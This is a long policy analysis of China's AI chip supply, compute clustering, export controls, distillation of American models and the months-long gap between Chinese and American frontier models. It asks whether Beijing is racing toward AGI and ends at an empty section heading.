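A shortage of chips is holding China back, not a lack of buildings or electricity. SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China for computers of all kinds, over 40 percent of America's 56 gigawatts. It also finds that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year.

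### How many chips China makes, and how good they are

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips, and each is far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's chips will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

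Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. The 950PR is suited to reading a user's prompt, the first stage of answering, and Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of them this year. The 950DT has faster memory and is better for training, but Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 of them. Even the 950DT does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 in a number format widely used for training. The rest of this year's chips, about 430,000, are older 910Cs.

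Sources disagree about what limits China's AI chip production. Chan blames fabrication. China's chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so they pass each wafer through older machines several times. This ruins more chips and makes the usable ones more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Ascend production would need at most 20,000, which would leave SMIC with spare capacity.

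Epoch AI's explanation fits both findings better. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to keep it supplied with data, and China makes very little of it. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it hoarded or smuggled in. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Most of Huawei's new chips are built for answering users rather than for training, but this may reflect memory supply more than a preference for applied AI, since the 950PR uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory.

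Chinese buyers have nevertheless moved to domestic suppliers. Nvidia held more than 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025, according to market data that Chan cites, Chinese suppliers held nearly 41 percent, and Huawei accounted for about half of that. Cambricon, a smaller rival, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026.

### DeepSeek's chips, according to the leak

In the leaked, unauthenticated transcript of his meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng says that Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, which he considers equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips.

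Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether these numbers make sense. A ratio of four to one is about right for answering users, a task limited mainly by memory. For training, one of Nvidia's best chips does the work of eight to ten Ascends, so the same 16,000 Ascends would match only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips.

Sixteen thousand Ascend 950DTs would be enough to serve DeepSeek's customers. Cunningham estimates that they could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day if most of the traffic went to DeepSeek's smaller model, and that DeepSeek's paying users need 3 to 10 trillion. But training a new model on them would be slow. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of the chips would take about 49 days to do the main training run for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3. At that rate, 16,000 would take about five months, and the main run may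 be only a fifth of the computing a new model requires.

DeepSeek has other chips. In the transcript, Liang mentions that the company can "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably Nvidia's. How many it has is unknown, but that number would be a far better measure of its ability to train a frontier model than the Huawei allocation is.

### Why small clusters prove little

China's small clusters are weak evidence about whether it wants to race to AGI, because both theories predict them. Supporters of the diffusion thesis say China has small clusters because it does not want to race, while supporters of the race thesis say it cannot get the chips. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two theories equally likely. Small clusters would be, say, 95 percent likely if China did not want to race, and perhaps 90 percent likely if it wanted to race but lacked chips. Seeing them should then move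 that person only from even odds to about 51 to 49.

Better evidence has to come from choices where the two theories part ways. Four such choices are open to inspection:

| What to look at | If China does not want to race | If China wants to race but lacks chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the scarce chips | Companies with the most customers | Laboratories working on AGI |
| How chips are grouped | Many sites, serving local users | A few sites, as large as possible |
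| Use of computing power rented abroad | Serving foreign customers | Training the strongest models |
| Response when America relaxes export rules | Modest buying | Buying everything on offer |

### Who gets the scarce chips

If the leak is accurate, Huawei seems to be allocating its chips on commercial grounds. Liang told investors that the "bigger internet companies" got more than DeepSeek did; ChinaTalk takes these to be ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek's 16,000 chips are about 1.5 percent of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. A government racing toward AGI would presumably have given more to the lab most committed to that goal.

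Liang's explanation weakens this inference. He said the internet companies need Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek can find Nvidia chips elsewhere, and that DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. A lab that prefers to train on Nvidia chips might not ask for many Ascends. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that labs generally share this preference because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. Cunningham adds that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

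If SemiAnalysis is right, SMIC could devote far more of its advanced capacity to AI chips than it does, and the state could presumably make it do so. But more processors would be useless without memory to go with them. So SMIC's use of its wafers, like the allocation of chips, is consistent with a China that isn't racing toward AGI but doesn't rule out a race.

### Pooled or scattered

ChinaTalk's Skeptic had a good point in early 2025, when China had enough AI chips for several 100,000-chip clusters but had spread them across many small sites.

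Official planning encouraged the scattering of data centres. The government's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme moves them inland, where power is cheap. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, counted 633 large data centres and 60 AI computing centres in 2023, a year into the programme. Sinolytics (2025), in *Chasing artificial general intelligence*, blamed mismatched power supplies, incompatible technology and inefficient institutions for holding back the national network meant to connect such centres.

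The Skeptic's point has weakened since then. Horinger now has more than 100,000 Ascend chips on one campus, about 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold. The food-delivery company Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham found the claim technically feasible and estimates that the main run would have taken about 33 days on chips like the Ascend 910B. ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, though in many separate buildings.

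The vacant data centres are also weaker evidence than they seem. According to SemiAnalysis, China's industry developed by renting small amounts of space to many tenants, which left it with empty buildings and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time. A hall may be empty because it cannot cool modern AI servers, so vacancy does not show that anyone has chips to spare.

Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Even if Beijing had seized them all and put them on one site, they would have equalled about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60 percent of Colossus 2. That site would still have been more than eight times the size of what China built at Horinger, but it would have taken nearly all of Huawei's best chips away from the companies, hospitals and ministries that use them. Beijing did not come close to doing this, which is fairly good evidence that the state is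 not currently racing toward AGI.

Even Horinger, whose servers can handle large training runs, may not be dedicated to training one model. Cottier and Bye think the campus serves many different users, as a cloud provider's would.

### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies have been free to rent Nvidia chips in other countries because American rules restricted where the chips went, not who used them over the internet. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that China would have access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s this way in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's total output for that year. SemiAnalysis expects the data-centre capacity that Chinese companies lease abroad to double to nearly 4 gigawatts between 2026 and 2029, not counting the hundreds of thousands of chips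 they rent from Western cloud providers.

At least one company, Moonshot, used the rented chips to train its best model, Kimi K3. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that these played a vital part in the training. A company that only wanted to sell applications of existing models would have had no reason to spend that money. This is the best evidence that chip scarcity, more than lack of interest, limits what the start-ups do.

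Chinese AI companies' spending and chip use don't show that they want AGI in particular. Moonshot competes with other model developers for customers and plans to list on the stock market, and a strong new model helps with both. ByteDance and Alibaba also have many users abroad, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their foreign chips between serving those users and training models.

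This route is now closing. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also requires a licence unless the customer is American, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

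### What happened when Washington relaxed the rules

The clearest test came in January 2026, when the Trump administration began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200, an older chip that is still better for training than anything Huawei makes, to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

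American regulators insisted that Nvidia H200 chips sold to Chinese companies stay inside China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Beijing told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations outside China. A company that obeyed both governments therefore could not use H200s anywhere.

Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, enough for another Horinger. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*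 (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

Beijing chose to protect the market for Chinese chips, even though its laboratories would have less computing power in the meantime. That is hard to reconcile with a government that expects AGI within a few years and intends to get there first, since such a government would take every H200 it could and worry about Huawei's sales later. Beijing may still be racing but expect a long race, in which dependence on a rival's chips would be fatal. That explanation is reasonable, but if it is right, China is not moving toward AGI as fast as its circumstances allow.

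Companies behaved differently from their government. They bought H200s when they could and otherwise rented chips abroad. They also seem to plan their spending around the chips they can get. After the November rule, Wu told investors that Alibaba might cut its long-term computing power targets and its overall investment plan, because changing rules around the world would affect where it could build. He still expects spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, when Alibaba's own chip division should be supplying more. Investors had watched Alibaba's cash shrink for months, so he had other reasons to promise restraint. If Alibaba does spend less next year, that would not by itself show that it had lost interest in AI.

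## How Chinese models stay close to the American frontier

Despite China's shortage of advanced chips, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. How Chinese laboratories keep up matters for the argument about a ban, because if American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones would have no new American models to copy and could advance only through their own research.

### Measuring the gap

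Epoch AI combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A Chinese model's lag is the time since the best American model had the same score. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States.

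The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, scores AI models by adapting a method that psychologists use to score exams. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

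In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead on CAISI's scale, which means it should solve a task more than nine times in ten if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time.

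Other testers have looked only at cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute ran 70 narrow tests of hacking skills, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 465*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares open-weight models with closed ones using the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these comparisons also measure how Chinese models perform.

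| Who measured | Models behind the frontier | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five subjects, some tests not public | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
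| Barry | GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about half a year. VandeHei (2026) reports in *Inside China's mind on AI* that most experts Axios talks to agree on that figure, but that nobody has a firm way to measure the gap.

The lag is smallest when a Chinese laboratory releases a new model, and it grows until the next release. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 158 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5 had reached about the same score in April, so K3 was at least three months behind at release. When Fable 5.2 set its record in November, K3 was at least seven months behind, although a newer Chinese model may have scored higher by then. Late that month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall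 behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. A fair estimate of the lag at the end of 2026 is half a year or slightly more.

### Why the gap could be larger or smaller

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models that were only two months old, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. The difference came from the choice of tests, and developers choose which results to publish. On GPQA, a well-known set of science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. V4 also beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests. But on abstract puzzles that the public cannot see, V4 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

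CAISI's result is more trustworthy because its testers chose their benchmarks before they saw any scores. Public questions can leak into a model's training data, and a test on which every model scores above 90 percent cannot show how far ahead the leader is. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed set of benchmarks is also misleading for tracking progress over several years, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was written.

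News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is even less informative. Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed" by March 2026, when the top American model led by 2.7 percent, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent in October.

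The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 was 3 percent below Claude Fable 5, the best Anthropic model on sale when K3 came out. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 was 37 percent below GPT-5.5. Adding 1,000 points to every score on either scale would shrink the percentage without changing the models.

Benchmarks may also overstate Chinese models' abilities by leaving out the messier parts of a job. Researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that no model was reliably good enough, but that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the closed models handled best.

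Unreleased American models are the largest unknown. CAISI compares only publicly available models, and American laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before everyone else, and its own staff presumably had it earlier. The hidden part of the lead matters most to anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, because laboratories do their research with their best internal models. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, but nobody has published evidence that these are far ahead of their released ones.

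Some testing choices make the gap look larger than it is for ordinary users. CAISI gives cybersecurity the same weight as each of the other four subjects, so a company that has not trained its model to hack gets a lower overall score. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target. The American models did so on an average of 20 flaws, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which customers cannot do.

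### What distillation contributes

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student learns from good worked examples, which is cheaper than finding solutions by trial and error or paying people to write them. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competing models.

A distilled model still needs chips for its own training, and it does not acquire all the abilities of the model whose answers it was trained on. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained a Chinese model on answers from OpenAI's o1, warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

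Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models in bulk, and in June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gathers the figures in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*:

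| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Even then, analysts did not attribute China's progress to distillation alone, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

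For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents. An American official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official was familiar with July talks in which American negotiators pressed Beijing over distillation, and Chinese developers would like credit for their own work.

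Chan told the House committee in April that the distillation campaigns were serious and the United States should prevent them, but that they "do not fully explain" China's progress. He pointed to original work in Chinese papers and technical reports, which American researchers recognise as genuine.

Anthropic's own numbers give Chan some support. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude, yet CAISI rated its V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, whereas the companies that copied most should have the best models if copying Claude were the main way to build one. The comparison is weak evidence, because Anthropic could count only the accounts it caught, and OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns against their own models. A few well-chosen questions may also be more useful than millions of ordinary ones.

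On Epoch AI's index, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It rose again to about 9 by November 2025, even though Chinese laboratories could distil American models throughout the year.

Kimi K3's uneven results may be evidence of distillation. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that K3's weak hacking scores fit the accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, that Moonshot distilled a model from Anthropic. American models' safeguards block much hacking advice, so a model trained on their answers would have seen few examples of it. But a company that had never made hacking a priority would get the same results.

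American laboratories are now sharing information to block distillation campaigns. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models stay close to the frontier, the gap should widen as access closes. But Washington tightened the rules on rented chips in the same months, so a wider gap in 2027 could result from either change.

Distillation appears to have helped Chinese companies substantially, probably some more than others, but the evidence doesn't show what share of their progress came from it. Much of the distillation that Reuters found also had a purpose other than catching up with American models. Beijing encourages the technique as a way to make small, cheap models for manufacturers, which fits AI Plus more than a race for AGI.

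### Research, efficiency and chips

Chinese researchers read the same papers as everyone else and write many of them. In 2022, as many as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were of Chinese origin, including those working abroad. The largest American companies now publish little about how they train their best models, while Chinese companies release detailed technical reports. As a result, Chinese laboratories increasingly learn from one another. Z.ai, for example, has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention design.

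Sparse attention reduces one of the main computing demands of a language model. In the standard design, the model compares each word with every word before it, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the work. A model with sparse attention compares each word only with the earlier words most likely to matter. Moonshot has built a different design that can handle a million word fragments at once with far less computing and memory.

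Less precise number formats also save memory. Storing each of a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 takes a quarter of the space. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run in a 4-bit format. Chan cites research that found such coarse rounding can make a model worse.

Efficiency does not fully replace American chips. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, in addition to the computing power Chinese companies legally rent abroad.

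*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China produces itself from what it gets from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, staff who return from American companies, ready-made training exercises that laboratories buy, and the use of American models as tools in Chinese research. The table below sorts the main sources by how much they depend on continued progress at the American frontier.

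| Source | What it needs from the American frontier | What would remain if the frontier stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | New results that American laboratories make public | Everything already in print, and all Chinese research |
| Distillation | Access to a stronger model | Lessons from the last American models on sale, until Chinese models matched them |
| American models as research tools | Access to the best coding and research models | The last models on sale, and Chinese substitutes |
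| Efficient designs and number formats | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Smuggled or rented chips | Nvidia's hardware; no American model is involved | Chips already in use, and new ones if the trade continued |
| Original Chinese work | Competition, and some ideas | Most of it |

When an American company releases a model with a new ability, everyone else learns that the ability is possible and roughly how much effort to invest in it. This form of help does not fit neatly into the table, but the quick copying that Tencent's Yao Shunyu described depends on it.

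### Where Chinese laboratories have led

According to the fast-follower thesis, Chinese companies stay close by reproducing what the leader has already shown to work, and rarely go first. American models have topped Epoch AI's index since 2023, which supports the thesis, but Chinese companies have led on narrower measures.

In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models carry out programming jobs with little help. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The ranking came from Arena, a company that asks people to vote between two models' answers. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

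These leads were narrow, and by October American models again held the top places on Epoch AI's general index. No Chinese laboratory in these cases demonstrated a new kind of ability that American ones then had to copy. DeepSeek's R1 came closest. It roughly matched the best American system in early 2025, and researchers everywhere learned from its published method how to train models that reason at length before answering. But about four months earlier, OpenAI had shown with o1 that such models worked.

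China's stronger claim to leadership is in efficiency and open-weight models. In late 2025, CAISI (2025) observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the global open-weight frontier. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than any earlier open-weight model. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, so each country's developers borrow from the other's.

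The thesis is therefore a good description of who reaches new capabilities first, but it is weaker as a claim about what Chinese researchers could do. Trying untested ideas at scale takes spare chips, which they lack, and a company that can learn from a leader at low cost has good reason to let the leader take the risks. Moonshot and DeepSeek have designed new architectures where doing so saved them chips. Their record as followers does not show whether they could invent their way past the present frontier.

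### Giving the models away

A model can become the one most developers use without being the best in the world. A foreign company can run an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines without sending its data to China, and nobody can cut off its access later. The online travel company Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and its chief executive has praised the model as fast, capable and cheap. Developers in Japan and Africa also build on Chinese models.

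Price is a large part of the appeal. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking and cost 40 percent less when it came out. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 less expensive than the cheapest similar American model on five of seven tests. A Mozilla study found Chinese open-weight models drastically cheaper and about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A customer who needs a chatbot to sort complaints will often accept that lag to pay less.

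In September, five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between many companies' models, were Chinese. That ranking overstates Chinese models' share of all AI use, because OpenRouter's users care more than most about price and many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. American companies also earn far more from their models, as Chan points out, and that income helps pay for chips.

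In return for releasing their models' weights, Chinese companies gain developers who know their tools, and Chinese cloud providers such as Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent gain something to sell in emerging markets. Releasing weights suits both a government that cares about diffusion and a founder like Liang, who wants AGI and talent more than revenue, so the practice is not evidence of whether diffusion or AGI matters more.

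Releasing weights is also irreversible, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. A ban on new systems would leave the existing ones in use. In a controlled test, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

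## Whether Beijing could switch to a race, and how it would show

A superintelligence ban might have to last for decades, and Chinese leaders who are not racing now could decide to start in that time. The danger depends on what would change their minds, how long a serious effort would take, and whether outsiders would notice in time.

### The chip programme as a precedent

When Beijing decides that a technology is essential, as it did with semiconductors, it makes the technology a strategic goal and concentrates money, people and companies on it. Chinese officials call this the whole-nation system.

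Beijing was trying to build up its domestic chip industry before the US restricted China's access to foreign chips. It started the Big Fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, but most Chinese companies kept buying foreign chips because they were better. In April 2018, the US government barred American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement, and ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. Washington lifted that ban in the summer, but it put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and stopped the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making Huawei's designs in 2020. In October 2022, it extended its controls to advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

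American export controls gave Chinese companies that depended on foreign chips their own reasons to buy from Chinese suppliers and help them improve, which Chinese subsidies had not done. Huawei bought stakes in dozens of firms that make materials, tools and design software. The Big Fund raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Much of the wider spending was wasteful. One factory project in Wuhan, with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan, collapsed without making a chip, and in 2022 anti-corruption investigators targeted several of the Big Fund's managers.

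China's effort to make its own advanced chips took years to produce results. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, more than five years after the ZTE ban and almost three after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. Huawei's output of AI chips this year will still provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. China also lacks a working factory that uses extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet produced a working chip.

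In its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, the Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, industrial machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on that list, and the plan's verb for AGI is "explore". *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen, 2026), published in the business magazine Caixin, describes the central government's tone on AI in the plan as "remarkably subdued". Adding AGI to the list of fields that deserve extraordinary measures would be a far stronger signal of a switch to a race than another mention of the term.

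### What an AGI push would need

A push for AGI would need a decision by China's top leaders, many good chips concentrated in a few places, strong researchers, buildings, electricity and someone to run it. China has the buildings, the electricity and the researchers. Getting the chips is the slowest part, and China is already working on that through its chip programme, for reasons that have little to do with AGI.

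Beijing is also planning to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres, according to Bloomberg's sources in June 2026, as reported in Nieuws.nl's *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters* (2026) ("China is building a national network of AI data centres"). State agencies were still drafting the plan and want 80 percent of the technology to be Chinese, writes Constantin (2026) in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*. Spending would average about $59 billion a year, roughly half of what the four biggest Chinese spenders are investing at their 2026 pace and an eleventh of what four American companies planned to spend this year. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, doubts that Chinese factories can supply enough chips for the projected 2028 timeline.

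The national computing grid is better suited to spreading applied AI than to racing toward AGI. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, which is hard over long distances, whereas linked regional centres are a sensible way to serve users across the country. At the World AI Conference in July, officials and engineers presented a plan to make computing power a public utility, as easy to use as a light switch. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes it as a decades-long initiative, a timetable that fits poorly with expecting AGI soon.

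Beijing would have difficulty finding someone to run the push. China's best AI researchers work for competing companies, and a forced merger could destroy what makes them productive. In the chip programme, Huawei was the obvious organiser. The nearest equivalent in AI research is DeepSeek, whose founder has structured the company so that almost no investor can tell him what to do.

If Xi Jinping decided tomorrow to race toward AGI, officials could probably pool existing chips within months, and a large training run would take a few months more. Adding many more chips would take years, as it has since 2018, so China would start the race with roughly the computing power it has now.

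### What happened in 2026

AI's closest equivalent to the ZTE shock came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. No Chinese company was among them. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated some of the reactions, including one from China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC. They pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws, but would have to find and fix those flaws themselves.

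The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented being refused access even for ordinary uses. According to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, they had no immediate plan to act against American developers but were preparing countermeasures, possibly sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese ones. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said China needed its own Mythos.

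These people were asking for better cyber defence, and none mentioned AGI, but the difference may not matter much in practice. Anthropic said that some of Mythos's hacking skill came from general improvements rather than deliberate training, so a government that wants a Chinese Mythos may have to pay for a stronger general model. This is probably the most plausible way for a state uninterested in AGI to end up funding work toward it.

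A writer for Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, argued that if American companies stop selling their best models, the laboratories trailing them will lose the chance to distil those models and will struggle even to find out how they work.

In July Huang Ping, an assistant dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, called AI an existential "knockout game" with the United States. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Huang wants "unconventional" reforms that would move basic research out of state universities, where rigid official metrics stifle creativity, and into leading companies. Huang also wants strong support for open-source AI, to undercut the expensive closed models of American companies. These proposals do not amount to a Manhattan Project. Huang is an academic writing on an institute's social media account, so the article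 shows that a race argument circulates in China, but not that officials accept it.

Xi's appearances give a better idea of official priorities. On 17 July he spoke at the World AI Conference, his first time attending in person since it began in 2018. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, reports that he asked for more help for poorer countries to use AI and opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He presented China as the generous supplier of a technology that America hoards. He closed by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. However, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that "control" has wider meanings in Chinese politics than control over AI systems, and that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security.

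In September Xi visited Washington, where he and President Trump agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not define an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. This official usage covers all AI, so the phrase needs careful reading from now on. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

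The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day American licensing rules for chips used remotely by Chinese companies took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that it was their third meeting of the year and lasted an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives AI one sentence, after trade, narcotics, illegal immigration and fraud. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, and Xinhua still used the term "artificial intelligence".

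A leader who thought AI progress over the next few years would decide the balance of world power might say more about it, or might say exactly this to keep his rival calm, so the summits are weak evidence about whether China is racing. They do show that Beijing was willing to talk about AI safety on the day Washington tightened China's access to chips.

### How Beijing would read a Western ban

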